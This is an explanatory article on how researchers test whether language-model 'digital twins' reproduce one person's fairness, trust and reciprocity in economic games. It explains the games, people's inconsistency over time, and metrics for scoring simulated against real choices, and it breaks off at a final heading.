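# Testing whether AI agents reproduce a specific person's fairness, trust and reciprocity

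## The games that measure fairness, trust and reciprocity

An economic game is a short decision with fixed rules in which the players' choices set how much two or more people receive, often in real money. Economists and psychologists use these games to measure social preferences, meaning how much people care about what others receive and how others have treated them, besides their own payoff. *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004), a guide for social scientists, describes these preferences as the way people rank different allocations of material payoffs. More recently, researchers have given a language model information about one real person, had it play the games as that person, and compared its choices with the person's own.

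The comparison matters for AI assistants that act on behalf of a person, called the *principal*. An assistant may have to split the cost of a shared holiday, decide whether a customer can pay later, or reply to a supplier who broke a promise. People would handle these cases differently, so a choice that suits one principal may be wrong for another. Can an assistant predict how its principal would divide money, extend credit or respond to a slight, and can a few games with small stakes test that prediction?

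A *digital twin*, or twin, is a language model that receives data about one real person and has to answer or act as that person would. The data can be an interview transcript, survey answers, a record of past choices or a *persona*. A persona is a written description of a real or invented character that a researcher places in the model's prompt (the text the model receives before it answers).

Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) argue for using games in *Economic Games*, a guide for psychologists, because money makes pretence costly. Anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but a player who wants to look more generous than they are in a paid game has to give up money.

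### Rules and selfish predictions

Each game has a benchmark, which is what players would do if they cared only about their own earnings and expected everyone else to do the same. Thielmann and colleagues point out that game theory does not require selfishness, although the benchmark is often called the "rational" choice. A player who gives money away can be rational if they prefer the resulting division. The selfish prediction follows only if the analyst assumes that players always prefer more money for themselves.

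The dollar amounts below, except those for the ultimatum game, come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026), a study of 1,052 US adults.

In the dictator game, one player receives $5 and decides how much of it to give to another participant, who has no say. A player who gives $2 keeps $3. A purely selfish player would give nothing.

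The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the proposer offers $2 and the responder accepts, the proposer gets $8 and the responder gets $2. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. We can find the selfish prediction by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working backwards. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. Park and colleagues did not include this game, so none of their five measures let a participant pay to punish someone.

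*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) introduced the trust game, which it called the investment game. In the version with small stakes, the first mover receives $3 and may send any part of it to the second mover. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second mover decides how much to return. If the first mover sends all $3, the second mover holds $9 and can return $4.50, so that both end with $4.50, or return nothing and leave the first mover with $0. By backward induction, a selfish second mover keeps everything, so a selfish first mover sends nothing, and the pair forgoes the $6 that tripling would have added. The game has the structure of an unsecured loan, and Schmitz, in *Reciprocity in multiple principals*, presents it to participants as one, with lenders as first movers and a borrower as second mover. Park and colleagues count the two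 roles as separate games, which is sensible because the roles involve different motives.

In the public goods game, four players start with $4 each and decide at the same time how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and divides it equally among all four. Each dollar contributed becomes two, but the contributor gets back only 50 cents of that. A player therefore earns more by keeping the dollar, no matter what the others do, so contributing nothing is a *dominant* strategy. If everyone follows it, each player ends with $4, instead of the $8 each would have if everyone contributed everything. The highest possible payoff, $10, goes to a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute everything and end with $6 each.

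The prisoner's dilemma has the same tension with two players and two options. If both cooperate, each gets $6. If both defect, each gets $4. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets $8 and the cooperator $2. Defecting pays $2 more whatever the other player does ($8 rather than $6, or $4 rather than $2), so two selfish players would be expected to defect.

### What each choice mixes together

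The games are useful because real players often depart from these predictions, but several motives can produce the same departure. Thielmann and colleagues list three relevant prosocial motives: altruism (raising the other person's payoff), concern for social welfare (raising the total payoff), and fairness (shrinking the gap between the players' payoffs). A dictator who gives away $2.50 of the $5 could be motivated by fairness, or by altruism and happen to stop at half. The gift isn't evidence of concern for the total, because the total is $5 whatever the dictator does.

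The dictator game is the easiest of these games to interpret because only one player acts, so there is no other player's move to anticipate or repay. In the other games, a choice can also depend on what a player expects others to do or on what another player has already done.

| Choice | Motives that can produce it | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in the dictator game | Altruism; fairness | Changing what it costs to give the other person a dollar |
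| A high offer in the ultimatum game | Fairness or altruism; fear of rejection | A dictator game over the same sum |
| Rejecting a low offer | Dislike of unequal shares; a wish to punish the proposer | The same low offer, drawn at random |
| Sending money in the trust game | Belief that money will come back; appetite for risk; altruism | A game in which nothing can come back |
| Returning money in the trust game | Altruism; fairness; reciprocity | The same starting amounts, with no first mover who chose them |
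| Contributing or cooperating | Concern for others; belief that others will do the same | Asking for the belief, or for a response to each thing others might do |

In the prisoner's dilemma in the last row of the table, cooperating costs a player $2 and gives the other player $4, whatever the other player does. Someone who values another person's dollar at more than half of their own will cooperate even with a partner they expect to defect. Someone who wants to cooperate only with cooperators will cooperate if they expect strangers to do the same, and defect if they don't. A twin could therefore reproduce a person's choice without reproducing their reasons, and it would then fail as soon as the partner's reputation changed.

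Some apparent generosity may also be confusion. Nielsen, Thielmann and colleagues (2021) contrast the finding that participants give money to a computer too, which is hard to explain as kindness, with the finding that people who score high on the personality trait Honesty-Humility give more. Detemple (2024), in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game*, asked participants how they perceived the two games and found that perceptions of the same game differed a good deal from person to person and shifted with the order in which people encountered the games.

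### Taking generosity out of trust and reciprocity

This mixing causes the most confusion in the trust game, because the game's name suggests that sending money measures trust and returning it measures reciprocity. In the original experiment by Berg and colleagues, first movers had $10 each and sent $5.16 on average, and second movers returned $4.66, so the average first mover lost money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf and colleagues, 2006) notes that first movers also lost money in many later experiments, which is some reason to doubt that people send money only as an investment.

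Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, dealt with the problem by adding two dictator games to the trust game. He ran the three with students at the University of Arizona, and both players began with $10 in the first two games:

- In game A, the ordinary trust game, the first mover sends any part of the $10, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover may return some.
- In game B, the first mover has the same choice and the experimenter triples the money in the same way, but the second mover cannot return anything.
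- In game C, the first mover decides nothing. The two players start with the amounts that a pair in game A held after the first transfer, and the second mover may pass money back.

Game B removes any reason to send money in the hope of a return, so people send money only because they like the resulting division. If *u* is the value that the first mover places on a pair of payoffs, with their own listed first, they send the amount *s* that maximizes *u*(10 − *s*, 10 + 3*s*). If the same person sends more than that in game A, the extra dollars lower *u* unless some money comes back, so the person must be counting on a return. For example, someone who sends $4 in game B and $6 in game A sends $4 out of generosity and the other $2 because they expect the second mover to return money. Comparing A with C works the same way for the second mover. If they return more in A than they would have passed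 back from identical holdings in C, the extra money is a response to the first mover's choice to be kind. Cox calls this positive reciprocity, and defines it as a motivation to repay generous or helpful actions.

Even after the subtraction, the $2 bet depends on both what the first mover believes about strangers and how much risk they will tolerate. Someone who expects a good return but dislikes risk can send as little as someone who expects a poor return but tolerates risk. Separating the two influences requires another measure, such as a direct question about the expected return or a choice between lotteries.

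Cox's first movers sent $5.97 on average in game A and $3.63 in game B, so about three-fifths of the average transfer can be explained without trust. Second movers returned $4.94 in game A and $2.06 in game C. The evidence for trust was solid on all three of his statistical tests (p = 0.010 on each). The evidence for reciprocity was weaker. A comparison of averages gave p = 0.018, a rank test gave p = 0.061, and a test comparing whole distributions found no significant difference.

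Two later online studies did not clearly replicate the reciprocity result. Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020), in *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, ran the three games on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with $1 in place of $10. First movers sent 62 cents when money could come back and 36 cents when it could not, a clear difference. Second movers returned 63 cents in the trust game and 54 cents in the control, which is not a significant difference. Weak evidence of reciprocity (p = 0.07) appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how long people had waited and how fast they decided. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, also replicated the trust result but not the reciprocity result, using US participants on Prolific, a recruitment site for online studies.

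Tests of digital twins mostly use people like these, adults who take part online for modest sums, rather than students in an Arizona laboratory. If such people return money mainly because they would have shared it anyway, a twin that predicts how much its person returns predicts their generosity but may not predict how they treat someone who has been kind to them. Some people may still return more after a deliberate kindness even if the average difference between games A and C is small, because averaging them with people who don't would hide the effect.

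Cox's data cannot settle this for any individual, because each person played only one of the three games and the comparisons are between groups. To apply his logic to one principal, a researcher has to have that person play all three. Detemple's order effect then becomes a problem, because playing the dictator game first may change how the person sees the trust game. A referee of Cox's paper raised a more basic concern that the three games might evoke different fairness norms and rules of thumb, so a person may have no fixed preference that carries over from one game to the next. Cox left this question to later work. It matters more for digital twins than it did for him, since a twin is useful to an assistant only if something about the person does carry over.

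### Asking for a response to every possible offer

In the ordinary trust game, the second mover responds once, to the amount that arrives. Under the *strategy method*, the second mover decides before learning what the first mover did, listing how much to return for each amount that could arrive, such as $3, $6 or $9. The experimenter then carries out the decision for the amount that arrives, so any decision on the list could cost the second mover real money.

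The full list can show a difference that a single response would miss. Suppose one person would return $1, $2 and $3 after receiving $3, $6 and $9, and another would return $0, $2 and $5. If only the $6 response is recorded, the two look identical. The full lists show that the first always returns a third, while the second gives nothing to a stingy partner and more than half to a trusting one. The second pattern is conditional reciprocity, and to match it a twin has to reproduce both how much the person returns overall and how steeply the returns rise with the amount received.

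Returns that rise with the transfer do not prove reciprocity, because the gap between the players rises too. In Cox's version, a transfer of *s* dollars leaves the first mover with 10 − *s* and the second with 10 + 3*s*, a gap of 4*s*. Returning 2*s* closes it. A second mover who cares only about equal shares will return $2 after a $1 transfer and $20 after a $10 transfer, whether or not the first mover was kind. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2016), in *Trust and reciprocity*, combined the strategy method with Cox's three games for this reason, and found evidence of reciprocity after accounting for the initial inequality. Their result is a reason not to treat the online failures as conclusive, although it comes from a different experiment and does not explain them.

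The same method gives a single measure of how much unfairness a responder will tolerate in the ultimatum game. The responder states whether they would accept each possible offer, and the measure is the lowest offer they would accept.

Of the choices in these games, rejecting an offer comes closest to retaliating against a slight. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. In a single anonymous encounter, this cannot win the responder better treatment later, so earnings cannot explain it. It does punish an unkind act at the responder's own expense, which economists call negative reciprocity. But *Reciprocal Motives*, an experimental paper on the question, notes that responders may also reject because they dislike unequal outcomes, and rejection leaves both players equal, with nothing. To separate the two motives, the paper uses Cox's method of running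 a small ultimatum game alongside two dictator controls.

An older experiment by Blount (1995), which Cox describes, separated the two explanations more directly. Some responders faced offers from a proposer who stood to gain from them, and others faced offers produced by a random draw. Responders rejected fewer of the random offers. A split is equally unequal whether a person or a random draw chose it, so the additional rejections in the ordinary game are a response to the proposer. When an uninvolved third party chose the split, rejections were either lower than in the ordinary game or about the same, depending on how the experimenter asked for decisions. The responses people list in advance under the strategy method may therefore differ from what they do when they receive an insulting offer.

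### Matching a population and matching a person

A simulation can reproduce how a group plays these games or how each person plays them, and only the second helps an assistant. Suppose Ruth gives $2.50 in the $5 dictator game and Omar gives nothing, but Ruth's simulated twin gives nothing and Omar's gives $2.50. The real and simulated pairs have the same average gift, $1.25, and the same distribution of choices. An economist studying how a group divides money would get the right answer, even though the simulation got both people wrong.

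Yet each twin is wrong about its own person by as much as the two people differ. An assistant that relied on Omar's twin to divide a bonus would give away half of what he would have kept, and one that relied on Ruth's twin would keep money that she wanted to share. A researcher could not detect either mistake from the group figures and would have to compare each twin's choice with its own person's.

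Simulations that predict every person exactly also reproduce the group, but simulations that are only close to each person may not. If both twins gave $1.25, the average would be correct and each twin would be closer to its person than in the swapped case, but the simulated group would include nobody who split the money evenly and nobody who kept it all. This is a practical danger because, in the study by Park and colleagues, none of the prompt-based simulations predicted people's game choices more closely than guessing the sample average for everyone.

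## How consistent people are in their own choices

Part of that shortfall may come from people's own inconsistency rather than from the simulations. If Ruth gives $2.50 in the dictator game today and $1 in two weeks, a simulation of her that gives the same answer both times must be wrong at least once. Knowing a person well only helps to predict the behaviour that stays the same over time, so we need to know how much stays the same before calling a simulation poor.

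Park and colleagues asked their participants to play the five games again after two weeks. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's second choices differed from their first by 0.21 on average, which would be about a dollar in the $5 dictator game. Guessing the sample average for everyone is off by 0.28, and guessing at random is off by 0.39. A person's earlier choices therefore predict their later ones only slightly better than the sample average does.

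### The same game, months later

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, repeatedly measured the same people's cooperation preferences in public goods games over five months. The group's preferences were very stable. Individual preferences were less stable, but still predicted later behaviour fairly accurately. Group figures can hide individual changes when people who become more cooperative offset those who become less so.

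For *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) brought 174 students in Zurich to the laboratory in February 2010 and again in May. Each time, the students made the same 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, and the researchers paid out three of those choices, picked at random. The choices varied in how much it cost the student to give the partner a dollar and in whether the student was ahead of or behind the partner.

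In 78 of the choices, the partner had already done something kind or unkind. For example, the partner could have imposed a split of 550 points for the student and 530 for themselves. Instead, they let the student choose between two splits: 1,050 for the student and 270 for the partner, or 690 and 390. This is kind because the partner loses points either way. A student who picks the second split gives up 360 points to pass 120 to the partner. If the student does this after the kindness, but not when the same two options appear without it, the difference is positive reciprocity. This comparison applies Cox's subtraction to one person's choices, which his own data did not allow.

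The researchers summarised each pattern of choices by the weight *w* that a person places on the other player's payoff:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

The weight can differ depending on whether the person is ahead or behind, and it can rise after a kind act and fall after an unkind one. Someone with weight *w* will pay up to *w*/(1 − *w*) dollars to give the other player one more dollar, so a weight of 0.25 means paying up to 33 cents. The model also allows for mistakes. The probability of choosing option X over option Y is

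1 / (1 + exp(−*σ*[*U*(X) − *U*(Y)]))

where *σ* measures how sensitive the person is to the difference in value. At *σ* = 0 they choose at random, and at a very large *σ* they always choose the option they value more. For anyone in between, reversals happen mostly when the two options are nearly equal in value to that person.

Bruhin and colleagues then let a statistical model sort the students into types without deciding in advance what the types should be. Three types gave the cleanest sorting:

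| Type | Share of students | When ahead of the partner | When behind the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | About 40% | Pays up to 86 cents to give $1 | Pays up to 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | About 50% | Pays up to 15 cents to give $1 | Pays up to 7 cents to give $1 |
| Behindness averse | About 10% | No significant willingness to give | Pays up to 78 cents to take $1 away |

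No purely selfish type emerged. The moderate altruists would probably look selfish in a study where generosity was always expensive, and Bruhin and colleagues suspect that this happened in several earlier studies. We shouldn't expect the same three types everywhere. Bruhin and colleagues describe a study by Kerschbamer and Müller (2017) of 3,500 people in a German internet panel, in which about two-thirds disliked inequality both when ahead and when behind, a type that did not appear among the Zurich students.

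After three months, 76% of the students fell into the same type as before, compared with the roughly 42% expected by chance given type shares of 40, 50 and 10%. The 76% excludes 14 students whom the researchers dropped because they kept reversing their choices as the cost of helping rose. Counting all 14 as having changed type lowers the share to 70%. Across the whole group, the average weight on positive reciprocity fell significantly between February and May, while the other weights did not. Positive reciprocity, or repaying kindness, was also the hardest motive to detect in the experiments built on Cox's design.

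### From one game to another

Consistency within one game is of little use to an assistant unless it extends to other situations. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected decisions from more than 1,400 online participants and found that people who cooperate in one game tend to cooperate in others. Decisions made about four months apart correlated about as strongly. They called this inclination to pay a cost for someone else's benefit the "cooperative phenotype". Willingness to punish people who break norms was unrelated to cooperation, so knowing how generous a person is may not help a twin predict how that person responds to someone who breaks a norm.

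Researchers still dispute what the correlation between games means. McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?*, question whether it shows a general propensity to cooperate. The games resemble one another in that most let participants give a stranger part of the money an experimenter has just given them. Someone who doesn't regard that money as really theirs would give in every game but might still bargain hard over their own wages.

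A more demanding approach is to estimate someone's preferences in one set of games and use them to predict what the same person does in another. Bruhin and colleagues did this with ten trust games in their second session. If the first mover trusted, the student could keep 1,200 points and leave the first mover with nothing, or give up some points so that the first mover received 900. The number of points the student had to give up rose from 0 to 900 over the ten games. Personality, cognitive skills and demographics together explained 5.9% of the variation in the students' choices. Adding predictions based on each student's type raised this to 34.9%.

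But some of that gain comes from taking the cost into account rather than from knowing the student. A student's age and personality are the same in all ten games, so they cannot explain why people become less trustworthy as the cost rises. The type-based predictions use the cost, so they would explain some of the variation even if every student were the same.

Estimating a separate set of weights for every student, 640 numbers instead of 12, raised the explained variation only from 34.9% to 37.4%. Bruhin and colleagues suggest that the individual estimates partly fit noise, which averages out in the estimates for each type. So it may be enough to base a twin on the person's general type. But finer differences may also exist that 117 choices are too few to measure.

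In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016) also found that a small number of types could describe how people behave, in this case across two-person games played outside the laboratory.

### Stakes, anonymity and labels

Even a consistent person may behave differently when the terms of the game change, but the size of the stake seems to matter less than one might expect, at least for modest sums. Cox's students, who had $10 each, sent almost the same share of their money as Mayo and colleagues' online participants, who had $1 each, both when the recipient could return some and when the recipient could not. The two samples differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

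People can choose differently when the money is real. Forsythe, Horowitz, Savin and Sefton (1994) found in *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments* that dictators gave less when dividing real money than when the division was hypothetical. They found no such difference in ultimatum offers, perhaps because even a selfish proposer has to offer enough to avoid rejection. A person's answers in a hypothetical dictator game may therefore overstate how much they would give with real money.

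Anonymity also reduces giving. When Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994) arranged a dictator game so that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, most dictators gave nothing. Park and colleagues cite research in which the chance to gain a good reputation raised generosity more among relatively self-interested people than among prosocial ones. Suppose Omar gives nothing in private but $2.50 when others can see, and Ruth gives $2.50 either way. They make the same choice in public, and a twin based only on Omar's public choices would get his private ones wrong.

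Anonymity is a more serious problem for a twin if people react to it differently than if it affects everyone equally, because the twin then has to predict each person's reaction. If anonymity lowered every gift by 50 cents, the twin could subtract 50 cents from each prediction and still rank people correctly by how much they give.

The name of a game can change how people play it. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". About a third cooperated under the first name and about two-thirds under the second. The researchers had also asked dormitory advisers, who had known the students for months, to pick out those most likely to cooperate and those most likely to defect, but these picks did not predict who cooperated.

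### The square-root ceiling

How well could a perfect simulation do? Suppose that each person has a stable tendency *T* in a game, and that each sitting adds a disturbance *e* unrelated to *T* or to the disturbance in the other sitting. The two choices are then

*x*₁ = *T* + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *T* + *e*₂

If the disturbances are equally large in both sittings, the correlation between the two sittings is the share of the variance that comes from the tendency:

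*R* = Var(*T*) / [Var(*T*) + Var(*e*)]

A perfect simulation would know *T* exactly, but could not know the disturbance. Its correlation with a single sitting would be

Var(*T*) / √(Var(*T*) × [Var(*T*) + Var(*e*)]) = √*R*

If people's choices in two sittings of a game correlate at 0.44, then on these assumptions even a simulation that captured everyone's tendencies perfectly would correlate with their choices on a given day at only about 0.66, the square root of 0.44.

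The ceiling is higher than 0.44 because a retest compares two noisy choices, whereas a perfect simulation adds no noise of its own to the comparison. A simulation could therefore predict someone's choice better than their own previous choice does. Averaging several past choices would also improve the prediction. With *R* = 0.44, the average of four earlier sittings would correlate with a new one at about 0.58, and the average of ten at about 0.62.

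A simulation's correlation with a single day's choice equals its correlation with the person's stable tendency, *T*, multiplied by the ceiling of 0.66. If it correlates with *T* at 0.5, it will correlate with a single day's choice at 0.33. Researchers can also work backwards, dividing an observed 0.33 by 0.66 to estimate how well the simulation tracks what is stable in people. Park and colleagues apply a version of this, called Spearman's correction, to their survey results, and also allow for variation between repeated runs of the simulation.

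This all depends on assumptions, some of which are doubtful. If people remember what they did two weeks earlier and repeat it to seem consistent, the disturbance from the first sitting carries over into the second, making both *R* and the ceiling too high. A misunderstanding of the rules that lasts through both sittings also raises *R*, although a simulation could in principle learn to predict the misunderstanding too.

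Real change in a person has the opposite effect. Someone who loses their job between the sittings may become more cautious with money and choose differently, even if they considered both choices carefully. A simulation built from an interview at the first sitting would have information about the person as they were that day, so it could predict that day's choice better than the ceiling allows. A two-week retest cannot separate this kind of change from noise.

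A ceiling calculated from the average retest correlation of several games may also fit none of them. For example, two games with retest correlations of 0.64 and 0.24 have ceilings of 0.80 and 0.49, but their average correlation of 0.44 gives a ceiling of 0.66. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) retested 86 students after three months on another measure of social preferences, social value orientation, which summarises how people divide money between themselves and others in a series of choices. The correlation was 0.60, which would put the ceiling at about 0.77.

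*R* depends on how much people differ from one another as well as on how steady each person is. If everyone in a sample gave between $2.40 and $2.60, changes of a few cents would be enough to bring *R* close to zero, even though each person's choice would be easy to predict to within 20 cents.

### Noise, or a response to the situation

A person may split the money evenly in one sitting and keep it all in the next. One interpretation, used in the model by Bruhin and colleagues, is that the change is noise around a stable preference. The model describes a person's fairness as a small set of weights she puts on someone else's payoff when she is ahead, behind, or responding to kindness or unkindness. Each additional choice helps to measure those weights more precisely, and an AI agent that gets one choice wrong may still have the right weights.

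On the other view, Ruth's preferences depend on the situation, including details the researcher has not recorded. She might share windfalls but keep what she has earned, or be less generous in the second sitting because a client has just failed to pay her. Her fairness would then be a rule that connects situations to choices. An average over the situations might not describe her in any of them, and more choices from the same game would not reveal the rule.

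Most people fell into the same type when they repeated 117 choices three months later, so something about them is stable. But the behindness-averse students are difficult to explain as a stable type with noise. Their estimated weights imply that they would never return money in the trust games, yet they often did when the cost was low or moderate. Only 56.5% of the students in this group in May had been in it in February. Bruhin and colleagues conclude that these students may react strongly to small changes in context, such as how obvious it is that the other player meant well. If so, part of what the model counts as error is a response to context that it leaves out.

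Comparing correlations can help separate the two views. If two games measure exactly the same tendency, and each has a retest correlation of 0.44, then people's choices in one game should also correlate with their choices in the other at 0.44. A correlation of 0.22 would mean that the underlying tendencies correlate at only 0.5 (0.22 divided by 0.44), so noise would explain only part of the disagreement between games. Peysakhovich and colleagues found correlations of similar strength across games and across months, which fits fairly well with a single tendency to cooperate. Some of the agreement between games could still come from people playing them in the same mood or wanting to look consistent.

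To measure how consistent one person is, say Ruth, a researcher would have to have her repeat the same game under the same conditions, then change one feature at a time, such as whether the other player can see who made the choice. If her choices vary no more after the change than they did across the repeated games, a single estimate of her generosity may be enough for both conditions. If they vary more, her AI twin has to account for what changed and how she responds to it.

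## How a match between person and simulation is scored

Researchers can compare a simulation's choices with the person's own in several ways, and a simulation can score well on one measure and badly on another. Because the games use different sums, Park and colleagues first put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1. Giving $2 of the $5 in the dictator game becomes 0.4, and sending $2 of the $3 in the trust game becomes 0.67. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0.

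### Average distance

The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average distance between simulated and real choices. If *x* is a person's choice in a game and *s* is the simulated choice,

MAE = average of |*s* − *x*| over all people and games

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report the same distance as an accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation / range)

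The range is the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the deviation is 1 and the range is 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy is 1 minus the mean absolute error (MAE).

Accuracy tends to sound better than it is, because a simulation can be 75% accurate without any information about the people it simulates. If people's choices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for everyone gives an accuracy of 0.75, and guessing at random gives about 0.67.

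Some researchers use "accuracy" for the share of answers that match exactly. Park and colleagues do this for survey questions with fixed options, so a close answer counts as wrong. The two meanings give the same score in the prisoner's dilemma because it has only two options.

### Correlation across games or across people

A correlation measures whether simulated choices are high where real choices are high:

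*r* = Σ(*s* − *s̄*)(*x* − *x̄*) / √[Σ(*s* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²]

Here *s̄* and *x̄* are the averages of the simulated and real choices. The result depends heavily on what the sums run over.

To calculate a *profile correlation*, the researcher correlates one person's choices with the simulation's choices across the games that person played, then averages the correlations over people. It is high if the simulation chooses larger amounts in the games where the person did. To calculate a *within-game correlation*, the researcher correlates the real and simulated choices across the people who played one game. It is high if the simulation chooses larger amounts for the people who chose larger amounts themselves. Peng and colleagues use the within-game correlation because social scientists more often want to know which people will do something.

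If most people send a larger share in the trust game than they give away in the dictator game, a simulation can get a high profile correlation for everyone by following that pattern. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their profile correlation largely rewards predicting which games draw larger amounts. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) used 17 decision tasks to test twins built from survey answers. As expected, profile correlations were medium to large, while correlations across people were mostly below 0.30. For about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than random answers could produce. Average accuracy, which was between 68% and 72% depending on the model, did not reveal these low correlations.

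With only five games, a single choice can also determine the profile correlation. Suppose Ruth's choices are 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 1, where the last is cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and her twin's are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 1. The profile correlation is 0.92, even though the twin reverses Ruth's pattern in the first four games. If only the twin's last choice changes, to defection, the correlation falls to almost −1.

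Averaging these correlations can distort them further. Researchers usually convert each one with Fisher's transformation,

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]

then average the *z* values and convert the result back. A correlation of exactly 1 has an infinite *z*, so Park and colleagues replace it with 0.999999, which has a *z* of about 7.3. A correlation of 0.5 has a *z* of only 0.55. If one person in ten has a perfect correlation and the other nine have 0.5, the average comes out at 0.84, whereas a plain average would be 0.55. This probably inflates the retest figure more than the simulations' figures, since anyone who repeats all their choices exactly has a perfect correlation with themselves.

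### The spread of choices

Researchers also check whether simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do:

spread ratio = standard deviation of simulated choices / standard deviation of real choices

A ratio below 1 means that the simulated people are more alike than the real people. Peng and colleagues treat a ratio close to 1 as progress, which is reasonable if the goal is a realistic population, but it is less clearly the right target for predicting one principal. Real choices include day-to-day noise, so a simulation that reproduced only each person's stable tendency would vary less than the real choices do. At a retest correlation of 0.44, its spread ratio would be 0.66, the square root of 0.44, which also appears in the ceiling on correlations. Adding variation to such a simulation would make its predictions worse.

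### Three people and two simulations

The scores can conflict, as a small example shows. Three people, A, B and C, make three choices each: the share they give in the dictator game, the share they send in the trust game and the share they return. Simulation 1 predicts C's answers for everyone, and Simulation 2 predicts each person's true answers plus 0.2.

| Person | Real choices (given, sent, returned) | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
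|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 |
| B | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.7, 1.0, 0.8 |
| C | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 |

Simulation 1 is off by 0.2 on all three choices for A and for B and exactly right for C, so its MAE is (6 × 0.2) / 9 = 0.133. Simulation 2 is off by 0.2 on all nine choices.

| Score | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|
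| MAE | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.8 |
| Profile correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Within-game correlation | Undefined | 1 |
| Spread ratio | 0 | 1 |

Simulation 1 scores better on MAE, although it does not distinguish A from B. The profile correlation is perfect for both simulations, because sending is highest and giving is lowest for all three people. The spread ratio shows that Simulation 1 treats everyone alike, but only the within-game correlation shows that Simulation 2 ranks people correctly. If Simulation 2 swapped its answers for A and B, as with Ruth's and Omar's twins earlier, the spread ratio would stay at 1 while the within-game correlation would fall to −1.

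Peng and colleagues asked people how much they felt a lack of control, and compared digital twins built from demographics alone with twins built from full survey records. The fuller records raised the correlation across people from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Squared errors make it easier to see why, because in any one game they split exactly into three parts:

average of (*s* − *x*)² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × SD(*s*) × SD(*x*) × (1 − *r*)

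Simulation 2's error of 0.2² = 0.04 comes entirely from the difference in means. Simulation 1 has the right mean in every game, and its error of 0.027 comes entirely from its lack of spread. A researcher who tested Simulation 2 on a few other people and found that it always overshoots by 0.2 could subtract 0.2 and make its predictions exact. No such correction would help Simulation 1, because its answers contain no information about how people differ. Zhang and Ma adjusted each question's average in simulated personality answers, which largely removed the differences in means but did little to improve the correlations across people.

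Simulation 1's within-game correlation is undefined because its answers never vary, so the formula divides zero by zero. Park and colleagues leave undefined correlations out of their averages, while Peng and colleagues set the correlation to 0 when the simulated answers do not vary. For example, if a simulation gives everyone the same answer in four games and has a correlation of 0.3 in the fifth, its average correlation is 0.3 under the first rule and 0.06 under the second.

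Scoring an undefined correlation as 0 seems fairer for within-game correlations, because a simulation that gives the same answer for everyone has failed to tell people apart. It would be unfair for some profile correlations. If Ruth and her simulation both gave exactly half in every game, the simulation would match her perfectly, but its profile correlation would be undefined and so would score 0.

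### Scoring stated probabilities

A simulation can also state how likely each choice is, instead of picking one. The *Brier score* measures the squared distance between that probability and what happened. For a choice with two options, such as the prisoner's dilemma,

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of cooperating, and *o* is 1 if the person cooperates and 0 if they defect. Lower is better. A simulation that states 0.8 scores 0.04 if the person cooperates and 0.64 if they defect. One that always states 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens. With more than two options, the researcher adds up the squared distances for all of them.

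The Brier score has the advantage of rewarding uncertain predictions about an inconsistent person. Suppose Omar would cooperate in seven out of ten prisoner's dilemmas. Predicting a 0.7 chance of cooperation gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49), which is better than the 0.30 from predicting 1. MAE would instead favour the simulation that predicted cooperation with certainty, because its expected error is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for a prediction of 0.7.

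To judge whether a Brier score is good, researchers compare it with a reference:

Brier skill score = 1 − (simulation's Brier score / reference Brier score)

Park and colleagues collected stated probabilities for 200 participants and used the sample's own distribution of answers as the reference. If 60% of a sample cooperates, giving everyone a 0.6 probability of cooperating scores 0.24. A simulation that scores 0.18 has a skill of 0.25 because its score is 25% lower than the reference. Skill is 0 if the simulation does only as well as the reference, and negative if it does worse.

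### What a simulation has to beat

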